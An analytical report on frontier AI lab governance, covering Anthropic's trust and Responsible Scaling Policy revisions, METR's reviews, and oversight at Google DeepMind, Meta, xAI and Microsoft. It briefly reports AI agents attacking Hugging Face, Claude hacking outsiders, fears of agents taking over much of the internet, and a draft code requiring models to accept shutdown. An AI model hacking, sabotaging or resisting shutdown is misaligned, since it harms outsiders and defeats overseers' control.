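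Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who warned about employees' wealth, raised this possibility with NPR. He imagined a fight over whether an advanced model is safe enough to release or needs another couple of months of tests. The founders and employees, he said, could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights." The people with the most money to lose from a delay could then remove the body meant to judge whether it was needed. Anthropic's employees may be able to do this with a vote, without the threat of mass resignation that OpenAI's employees needed to defeat their board in 2023.

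The way Anthropic distributes the Class E shares partly answers Tallarita. Employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. Most of the votes would therefore belong to people who have promised to give away much of their wealth and may care more about the mission than their colleagues do. But they would not necessarily side with the trustees. Someone who has pledged $10 million of stock to fight malaria also has a reason to want a high share price, and someone who trusts the founders may think the trustees are wrong about the model.

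Requiring all seven founders to agree is a better safeguard, because it would fail only if every one of them preferred abolishing the trust to accepting the delay. A shareholder vote at a listed company would also be public and take weeks to arrange, so it could work in a dispute over a delay of several months but would be of little use in one over a launch next week.

The founders might not need to hold the vote. Trustees who expected to lose it might accept a compromise, such as two weeks of extra tests instead of two months, and outsiders might never learn that the trustees had wanted more. Founders who feared the publicity might also give way before the trustees removed anyone. A lack of public conflict is therefore hard to interpret, because it could mean that the trust and the founders agree, or that one side has learned not to press its demands.

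## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: promises, revisions and delays

Anthropic's rules for handling a dangerous model are in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary safety framework it first published in September 2023. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, whose trustees elect directors. So the people the policy is meant to restrain can rewrite it, and they had done so eight times by July 2026.

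### Who decides under the policy

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The first covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the second covers replacing the scarce experts a team would need to design new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could commit sabotage with catastrophic results. The fourth covers automated research, for now mainly on AI itself, because it could make all the other dangers arrive very quickly.

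Each threshold comes with two lists of safeguards. One is Anthropic's own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The other, which is usually stricter, describes what every frontier developer should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the safeguards on this second list "unilaterally."

A staff member called the *Responsible Scaling Officer* runs the policy. The officer approves decisions about training and release, checks major contracts, makes sure the safety work has enough resources, and interprets unclear passages in the policy. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* on its models. Internal experts draft it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead, and they tell the board and the trust afterward.

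The trustees have something close to a veto in one exceptional case. Anthropic might argue that its models add little to the dangers that other companies' models already pose, which it calls *marginal risk analysis*. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. But the policy doesn't specify who determines whether the role was major, and the chief executive and the officer are best placed to do it. The board could also delete the requirement, since it only has to consult the trustees about changes.

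Staff who suspect a breach can report it, anonymously if they like, to the officer or to an executive who does not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one director must receive it. The board hears about all such reports every quarter, and promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate.

The requirement that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report may be a better protection than the reporting channel. If Halden's researcher had seen the final assessment, she would have known that her finding about long jobs appeared only in an appendix, and could have objected before the launch.

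### The promise to define the next level

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First policy, with a promise to define each safety level in advance |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | More flexible tests and safeguards; full testing every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | No more promise to define the next level |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrower security standard |
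| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | End of the unilateral commitment; Risk Reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; a reminder that Anthropic may still pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | The trust may request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | New threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Threshold for AI research revised again; fewer staff see unredacted reports |

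The first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 was the next level of risk. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, this promise included "warning sign evaluations," tests for signs that a model was nearing the next level. The promise was valuable because Anthropic would write the rules for a more dangerous model before it had one to sell.

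In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. It applied them as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model would help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete noticed that the promised ASL-4 tests did not exist. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. But according to the changelog in Anthropic's current policy, the decision not to define the next level in advance came in version 2.1, about seven weeks before the launch. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, so defining the next one in advance "would add unnecessary complexity." It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

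The explanation is reasonable. A model that is dangerous in biology can be harmless as a researcher, and the 2025 policy included thresholds for stronger safeguards than ASL-3. But it lacked the warning tests, and Anthropic can reconsider its thresholds without writing any new rules. The company was also not very open about the change. On its public page of past versions, Anthropic (2026) describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentions the new promise but not the end of the old one. Readers could find that only in a linked document that marked the changes to the text.

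Version 2.2 loosened the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that weapons misuse would require many people to have an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a *jailbreak* (a trick that gets around a model's safeguards) than through theft by one of a few employees. That may be right, but the change took effect just days before Opus 4 went on sale and Anthropic first had to meet the standard.

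In 2024, after reviewing the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then doubled the interval between rounds, saying the shorter one had led to rushed testing. The three-day delay is trivial, and the longer interval may well produce better tests. Still, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a bad rule or dropping an inconvenient one, especially when the company itself publishes the reasons.

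When Obsolete questioned the value of Anthropic's commitment, a company spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time and cited the procedure for approving changes. At that point, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had chosen only one of the company's directors, and the chief executive, who proposes changes to the policy, was also on the board.

### Version 3 and the end of the unilateral commitment

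Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the RSP a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in Version 3.0, in February 2026, and attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Earlier versions had already left room to relax the safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones.

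Anthropic kept a duty to delay in two cases. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model (one past the threshold for AI research) and clearly no competitor is about to build one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic must then match their precautions and delay until it has done so. In any other situation, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

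So the duty applies when Anthropic is far enough ahead to absorb a delay, or when its competitors are being careful too. It doesn't apply when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic thinks pausing in that case would achieve nothing. But for people outside the company, a promise would have been most useful then, because a company needs little encouragement to pause when it has little to lose.

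GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, narrowly sided with Anthropic in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thought honesty about constraints was better than commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice. It also valued the new Risk Reports, though it noted that they rely largely on Anthropic's own account, and it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

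GovAI is right if Anthropic would have broken the old promise anyway. But the promise mattered even without a penalty for breaking it, because somebody had to show that the safeguards were adequate before training or release could continue, and a director or researcher who wanted to wait could point to it. This is close to Aghion and Tirole's exception for ruinous projects. Under version 3, the chief executive and the officer have to explain why they believe the benefits justify the risk, but they can do so while the safeguards are still incomplete.

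The board approved version 3.0 seven weeks before directors appointed by the trust became a majority. About two weeks after they did, version 3.2 gave the trustees regular briefings and a say over outside reviews. It is not known whether the new majority asked for these changes.

Anthropic also began to publish safety goals, which it describes as targets to grade itself against, not hard commitments. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an automated way of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its jailbreak bounty program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on October 6, 2026. Anthropic graded itself, but a dated goal with a stated test is easier to check than a general promise of adequate safeguards.

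### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic considers the AI research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to speed up further. Doubling means two normal years of progress in one. For example, if compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and a doubled pace would make it 81-fold (9 × 9).

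Version 3.4 clarified that AI can double the pace of progress, compared with a world without it, and still not cross the threshold if the overall rate stays the same as before. Anthropic's reason is that a steady trend is weak evidence of a runaway one. For example, if other sources of progress slowed so much that a year without AI tools would bring only a threefold gain, the tools might restore the previous ninefold gain, which would otherwise take two years.

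In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR then examined the private version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

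The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. METR's separate estimate for October was also about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, so whoever applies the rule can defend either answer. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion on November 10, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It disclosed this in an amendment to its prospectus, nine days before its shares began trading, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. In an earlier amendment, the company had added that it had in the past recognized an acceleration only after it occurred. The timing suggests that outside review and the duty to be accurate with investors both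 put pressure on the company, though neither is known to have been decisive.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's own plan calls for logging and monitoring all critical AI development, ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and Risk Reports that outsiders review, but it does not require a pause. The stricter industry list includes a strong argument that neither state-backed thieves nor the company's most privileged insiders, including its chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration and committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without the safeguards attached to that threshold.

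The outside reviews are the clearest gain from version 3, since the nonprofit METR questioned an important conclusion of Anthropic's within three months. But the public still has to take the reviewer's word. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster." Both reasons are plausible, but an outsider can't easily tell how much each one mattered.

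### Decisions that cost money

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos after internal tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On June 9 it began general sales of Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards against certain high-risk uses in hacking, biology and chemistry. The original Mythos remained limited to selected partners, WXXI News reported.

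None of the policy's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, so the RSP apparently did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos. The company's leaders chose to, and gave up revenue from a finished model. As Stavros Gadinis noted, they did so when they felt ahead of their competitors. The policy similarly requires a delay when the company has a clear lead. The Mythos decision doesn't show whether Anthropic's leaders would hold back a comparable model if OpenAI were a few weeks behind.

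The dispute with the Pentagon was about how customers use a model. Anthropic had sold to US defense and intelligence agencies through the contractor Palantir since 2024, so it did not object to military work in general. But it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Talks collapsed in February 2026, and the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

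Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, wrote that the designation could be devastating for the company's finances. He also reported that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute until a memo leaked in which Amodei called President Trump a petty dictator. Amodei apologized. The memo may therefore have caused part of the loss. The refusal is still the best evidence that Anthropic will accept a large loss, because the company held to its terms after the government threatened it.

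In the latest delay, Amodei announced on November 30 that pretraining of Anthropic's next frontier model would begin in January instead of November. He said that no incident had prompted the change. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, after moving dozens earlier, and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

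The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors did not obviously react badly to the delay, though one volatile morning is weak evidence.

### What Calvin and Amodei argued about

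In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer known for his work at the AI advocacy group Encode, published nine reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Amodei replied at length. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the exchange, which followed the leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

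Calvin's strongest examples concern Anthropic's rules. He cited version 3 of the RSP for abandoning the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. He described a second document, the "frontier compliance framework," as weaker than the RSP and said it has no binding provision on the models that Anthropic uses internally. Anthropic addresses the requirements of California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. If the law's fines for violating a published framework apply only to those documents, breaking the RSP itself would harm only the company's reputation.

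He also gave an example about candor. Anthropic had told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals," but later walked back that claim.

Amodei answered by listing decisions he considered commercially costly. Anthropic supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It filters biology requests aggressively, delayed Mythos, fought the Pentagon over its terms, and doesn't sell to companies based in China. It also committed 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. He treated some of the other things Calvin complained about, such as $500 billion in computing deals, as ordinary business. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the draft bill better, and defended the changes to the RSP as necessary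 flexibility.

Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had given up a great deal in Amodei's examples but thought other considerations had forced several of those decisions. Even if all of them were voluntary, they don't rebut Calvin's best points, which concerned rules that would have obliged Anthropic's leaders to be cautious and that they have since loosened. A company can make cautious choices and still loosen the rules that require them. Its record is then a reason to trust the present leaders, but it gives little assurance about a successor, or about the same people under more pressure.

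### What Anthropic will do alone

In his promises about the future, Amodei also separates what Anthropic does from what it thinks everyone should do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), dated September 12, 2026, he called for slower improvement in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up AI development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He thought the extra time would be useful now because the new models are worth studying.

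| Step in the essay | What Anthropic promised to do alone | What depends on others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside assessors access like that of employees | Governments requiring the same of competitors |
| Coordination among companies in democracies | Nothing specific | Common safety standards and limits on the pace, with government help on legal obstacles |
| Global coordination | Nothing specific | Agreement with authoritarian governments, and ways to verify it |

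By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would accept them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, also supported the essay. The other steps rely on governments, but Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook."

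In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. One limit would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and may lengthen it over time. The difference is a rough measure of how much caution the company will accept while its competitors are not required to wait.

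Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, and argues that Anthropic influences the industry most when it leads. According to Calvin, the company had gone further, commenting that "you can't do safety from second place." Amodei concedes in a footnote to the November essay that leading by example also works, though less powerfully, for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to stay in front pushes the others to race as well. If influence from second place is merely weaker, Anthropic could accept longer delays than its strategy suggests, though nobody has measured how much weaker it would be.

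Amodei has also made promises that do not depend on what competitors do. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. On the day of the listing, he said that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in its models and "will not bend to either business nor political pressure," WXXI News reported. These promises are stronger than anything in version 3.4 but are not part of it, so the officer has no duty to enforce them and staff cannot report a breach of them under the policy. The January training date is an early test. Anthropic will decide for itself whether its security and safety are satisfactory by then, and has said that it will wait longer if they are not.

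## Laboratories owned by a larger company or controlled by one founder

At Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft, which also build frontier models, either a parent company's management and board or a controlling founder has the final say. None of these companies answers to a body whose job is to hold it to its mission, like Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation.

| Laboratory | Head | Who can overrule the head | What outsiders can see |
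| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet; Alphabet's board | Safety framework, model cards (short reports on each model) and some test results |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Alexandr Wang | Mark Zuckerberg | Safety framework and a safety report on the Muse Spark model |
| xAI | Elon Musk | SpaceX's board on paper, but Musk controls the company | Safety framework, some of the standing instructions for its Grok models, and SpaceX's filings |
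| Microsoft AI | Mustafa Suleyman | Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive; Microsoft's board | Safety framework, with a fairly detailed account of who decides |

### Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. The founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, possibly one used by nonprofits, because they did not think a single company should control the most powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google ended the talks in 2021. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge. The combined laboratory builds the Gemini models used in Google's products, so its launch dates matter to the whole company.

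Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares ten, and its Class C shares none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of Class B and so hold slightly more than half of all the votes. Together they could replace the board that oversees Pichai without any other shareholder's support.

Several councils inside the company review safety. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to approve the plan for dealing with a dangerous capability when tests suggested that a model was nearing it. The framework's examples were the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. It introduced them with "such as" and joined them with "and/or," so approval from any one of them, or from another body, would have been enough. Shane Legg, a co-founder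 of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The laboratory's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and a vice president, Helen King, chair the Responsibility and Safety Council, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is vaguer. Its governance section is a single paragraph that names no council. Before a launch, an "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and Alphabet directors, advises the board and management on long-term risks and opportunities. Some directors therefore discuss the dangers of AGI regularly, but the council only makes recommendations.

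*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI, criticizes the framework for not explaining who can block a launch or what happens when internal teams disagree. The post still calls the new version an improvement, partly because Google now reviews some risks before they become severe. It also approves of the apparent lack of a separate compliance document like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, because without one, a breach of the framework itself could probably bring a fine under California's SB 53.

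Version 2.0 of Google's safety policy said the company might pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.1 requires safeguards against misuse before Google releases a model but not before it trains the model further, although Google must still judge its security adequate. Google may also count a competitor's weaker safeguards in favor of a launch, on the grounds that its own model would then add little risk. Anthropic's policy allows a similar argument, but its board and trust must approve if the argument plays a major role.

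A laboratory head's personal caution is a poor guide to what the parent company will do. Hassabis has said he would back a pause, but he doesn't control Google's political work. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies, outside experts found a gap between his public statements and Google's conduct, and called the company "largely uncooperative on policy."

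### Meta

Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive. He owns roughly 13 percent of the shares but holds about 61 percent of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. In June 2025 he reorganized the company's AI research into Meta Superintelligence Labs and appointed Wang, who had founded the data company Scale AI, to lead it as chief AI officer.

Other shareholders can put proposals to a vote at Meta's annual meeting, though most such proposals are only advisory. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked the company to report every year on the risks of misinformation from generative AI, and about 17 percent of the votes went in favor. If Zuckerberg voted against the proposal, it must have won more than two-fifths of everyone else's votes. Even with all of those votes, it would have failed, with 39 percent of the total. The results are a useful measure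 of how worried other investors are if Zuckerberg's votes are subtracted first.

Meta's framework doesn't give the company's directors power over releases either, according to the Future of Life Institute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta had clearly committed to stop developing a model if its safeguards failed, but that this applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor had already released something equally dangerous, Meta could argue that the commitment didn't apply. The institute's reviewers think Meta has since weakened its commitment to pause.

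Meta told the institute that it was writing rules for employees to report catastrophic risks or breaches of the framework, anonymously if they choose. All reports would go to an internal governance office, the director of alignment and risk, and the chief AI officer. A complaint about a rushed launch would therefore reach Wang, who runs the laboratory planning the launch. Meta's directors would also learn of it through the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires, but they have little power over Zuckerberg.

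The reviewers thought Meta's written protections for whistleblowers were reasonable, but they marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that forbade criticism of it and for other cases of suppressed dissent.

### xAI

A stated mission does little to constrain a company if the controlling owner can remove it, as xAI's history shows. Musk's company registered in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary business. The next month it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's counterpart to a PBC, with the purpose of making "a material positive impact on society and the environment." It dropped that status in May 2024 without announcing it. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI kept calling itself a benefit corporation in court until at least May 2025, in a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission.

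The public did not learn of the change for at least a year. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to drop their missions, because somebody besides the chief executive would have to agree.

On February 2, 2026, Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, confirmed that it had acquired xAI in exchange for shares, valuing xAI at roughly $250 billion. SpaceX, which also sells computing power to Anthropic, listed on the stock market in June. The listing requires it to publish audited accounts and warn investors about material risks, so outsiders may learn more about xAI's finances and lawsuits than they did when it was private. But because Musk kept control of SpaceX, investors who object to how he runs the laboratory can only sell their shares.

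xAI's safety framework doesn't restrain him much. A draft contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI had also released that model without a model card, despite a commitment to share test results. In the final framework, xAI writes that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable."

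The Future of Life Institute found no defined decision-maker in xAI's framework, no advisory or audit body, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company. The missing decision-maker may matter least, since Elon Musk is widely known to make the decisions at xAI. The lack of anyone to advise or check him is more serious.

### Microsoft

Microsoft is the only one of the four parent companies without a controlling shareholder. Each share carries one vote, and no holder comes close to a majority. Nadella can overrule Suleyman, and the directors can dismiss Nadella, a power that Meta's directors don't have over Zuckerberg in practice.

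Microsoft's safety framework relies on the ordinary controls of a large company. Designated senior executives are responsible for risks, and the company's independent internal audit covers the framework. Staff can report concerns anonymously, with protection from retaliation. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft the highest marks of any company for naming who is responsible, for internal audit, and for explaining its governance to the public. But Microsoft scored only 7 percent for identifying risks, and clear responsibility is less useful if executives don't hear about a danger because nobody was looking for it.

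In September 2026 Microsoft also published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

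Even with a code like this, someone must decide whether to sell a model that sometimes breaks it. Microsoft's framework gives senior executives authority over risk, so they would probably decide on any exception. Nadella or the board could overrule them, but there is no outside trustee or charity to consult.

### How the companies score

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. A company gets 0 percent on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention and 100 percent for an exemplary provision. Writing "we may" scores lower than writing "we will." The governance area covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, audits,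 board oversight, risk culture and openness.

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Only four indicators concern governance. Three of them cover whistleblowing, and the fourth covers the company's legal structure and mandate. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Separate mission body | Governance score from Stelling and colleagues | Average of their other three areas | Governance grade from the Future of Life Institute |
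| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | 49% | 29% | B |
| OpenAI | Yes | 35% | 33% | C |
| Microsoft | No | 25% | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | No | 16% | 16% | F |
| Meta | No | 15% | 23% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | No | 12% | 23% | C- |

Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which still contained the unilateral commitment that the company withdrew in 2026. None of the 12 companies scored above 49 percent for governance, and the median was 20 percent. A company that adopted the best provision that any of the 12 had published for each criterion would score 75 percent. Stelling and colleagues therefore suggest that improving governance mostly means adopting existing practices, such as the risk committees and internal audits long used in banking.

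xAI and Google DeepMind change places between the two rankings. xAI beats Google DeepMind on the text of its framework but gets an F from the experts, who also looked at conduct and unpublished policies. Google gave the institute details of its whistleblowing policy in a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI did not respond to that survey. A framework with little detail may conceal a working system of review, as it perhaps does at Google, or the absence of one.

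### Whether a mission structure explains the difference

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with a mission structure, average 42 percent for governance, compared with 17 percent for the other four. But part of this gap exists because the criteria give companies points for their structure. Anthropic earned 75 percent on one criterion for having its trust, and OpenAI earned 90 percent on another for its Safety and Security Committee. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also treats legal structure as part of governance, and it praised its top-ranked company's status as a public benefit corporation as a sign of commitment.

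In the three areas outside governance, Anthropic and OpenAI average 31 percent and the others 20 percent, a gap of 11 points instead of 25. Meta scored higher than Anthropic for analyzing risks, with 27 percent to Anthropic's 21. In the Future of Life Institute's ratings of whistleblowing policies, Google got 5.6 out of 10, close to Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4, while Meta got 4.7 and xAI 1.0.

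G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored 38 percent for governance, more than OpenAI, although it scored zero for having an oversight body beyond its board. It has an internal committee for frontier AI and promises yearly outside audits. SaferAI, which later graded G42, had helped write the company's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Still, G42's score shows that a company can publish strong rules without a mission structure.

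Six companies are also too few to rule out luck, though it is an unlikely explanation. If structure were unrelated to governance scores, each of the 15 possible pairs of companies would be equally likely to take the top two places, and Anthropic and OpenAI would take them about 7 percent of the time.

A larger sample would not by itself show whether a company's structure affects its safety score. Founders who worry about AI may both give up some control and write stricter safety policies, so their attitude would explain both the structure and the score. Companies with a mission structure may also publish more because their reputation depends on appearing safe. Separating these explanations would require companies that changed their structure while their leaders, products and competitors stayed much the same.

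The available changes don't provide that test. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave xAI 1.17 overall and Meta 1.10, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. By the summer of 2026, xAI had fallen to 0.65 and Meta had risen to 1.32. xAI had joined SpaceX between the two editions, but it had also stopped answering the survey, and the institute had added two indicators on real-world harm and military use. Zuckerberg's control of Meta stayed the same, but the reviewers noticed a change in the company's attitude to AI risk after new leaders took over its AI work. This suggests that who runs a laboratory can matter as much as its legal form.

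### The case for a parent company or a single owner

A parent company with another profitable business can afford to delay a model. If a delay cost $2 billion in revenue in one quarter, a company that earned $4 billion a quarter, all of it from AI models, would lose half its revenue and might have to ask investors for money on worse terms. A parent with quarterly revenue of $100 billion from advertising or software would lose 2 percent. Google, Meta and Microsoft therefore don't need to sell any particular model to survive, while OpenAI and Anthropic can't be as confident of that.

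Funding from a parent company also keeps outside investors from bargaining over the laboratory's legal form. OpenAI's investors could press for a restructuring, but Google DeepMind has no outside investors who could do the same, because it raises no money of its own. Its researchers can plan work that takes years, as long as Alphabet's management continues to value that work.

Concentrated control also makes responsibility clear. If Zuckerberg decided to hold back a model for six months, investors couldn't remove him, and a tied vote between founders and trustees couldn't block the delay. He also couldn't blame a board or committee for the decision. A controlling owner with a rich company behind him is much harder to threaten than OpenAI's directors were in 2023.

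These advantages depend on whether the owner wants to use them, since the money that could pay for a delay could also pay for faster development. The parent's main business can also be a reason to hurry. If Google's managers believe that chatbots will replace its search engine, a delay also puts advertising revenue at risk, and the 2 percent in the example is far too low. The merger of DeepMind and Google Brain soon after ChatGPT appeared suggests that Google felt this pressure.

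These companies haven't used their financial security to make firmer promises either. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their commitments to pause, just as OpenAI and Anthropic did. They may still delay models without outsiders noticing, since outsiders rarely know the planned launch date. But the owner doesn't have to explain such a choice to anyone who could reverse it, and whoever takes over his shares or job may choose differently.

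## Stock markets, lenders and computing contracts

Google can pay for a delayed model out of its advertising revenue. Anthropic earns nearly all its money from AI, so it would have to cover a delay from its own sales and savings or raise more money from investors and lenders. Outside shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares. Lenders can charge more, and suppliers can demand payment for chips that Anthropic isn't using. Shareholders, lenders and suppliers can therefore influence a safety decision even when they have no part in making it.

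### The listing and the money in hand

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after the largest stock offering on record. Investors paid $83 a share, or $81.3 billion in total, of which about $2 billion went to selling shareholders. Seven technology companies also bought $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Anthropic expected to receive about $104.8 billion from the two sales after fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

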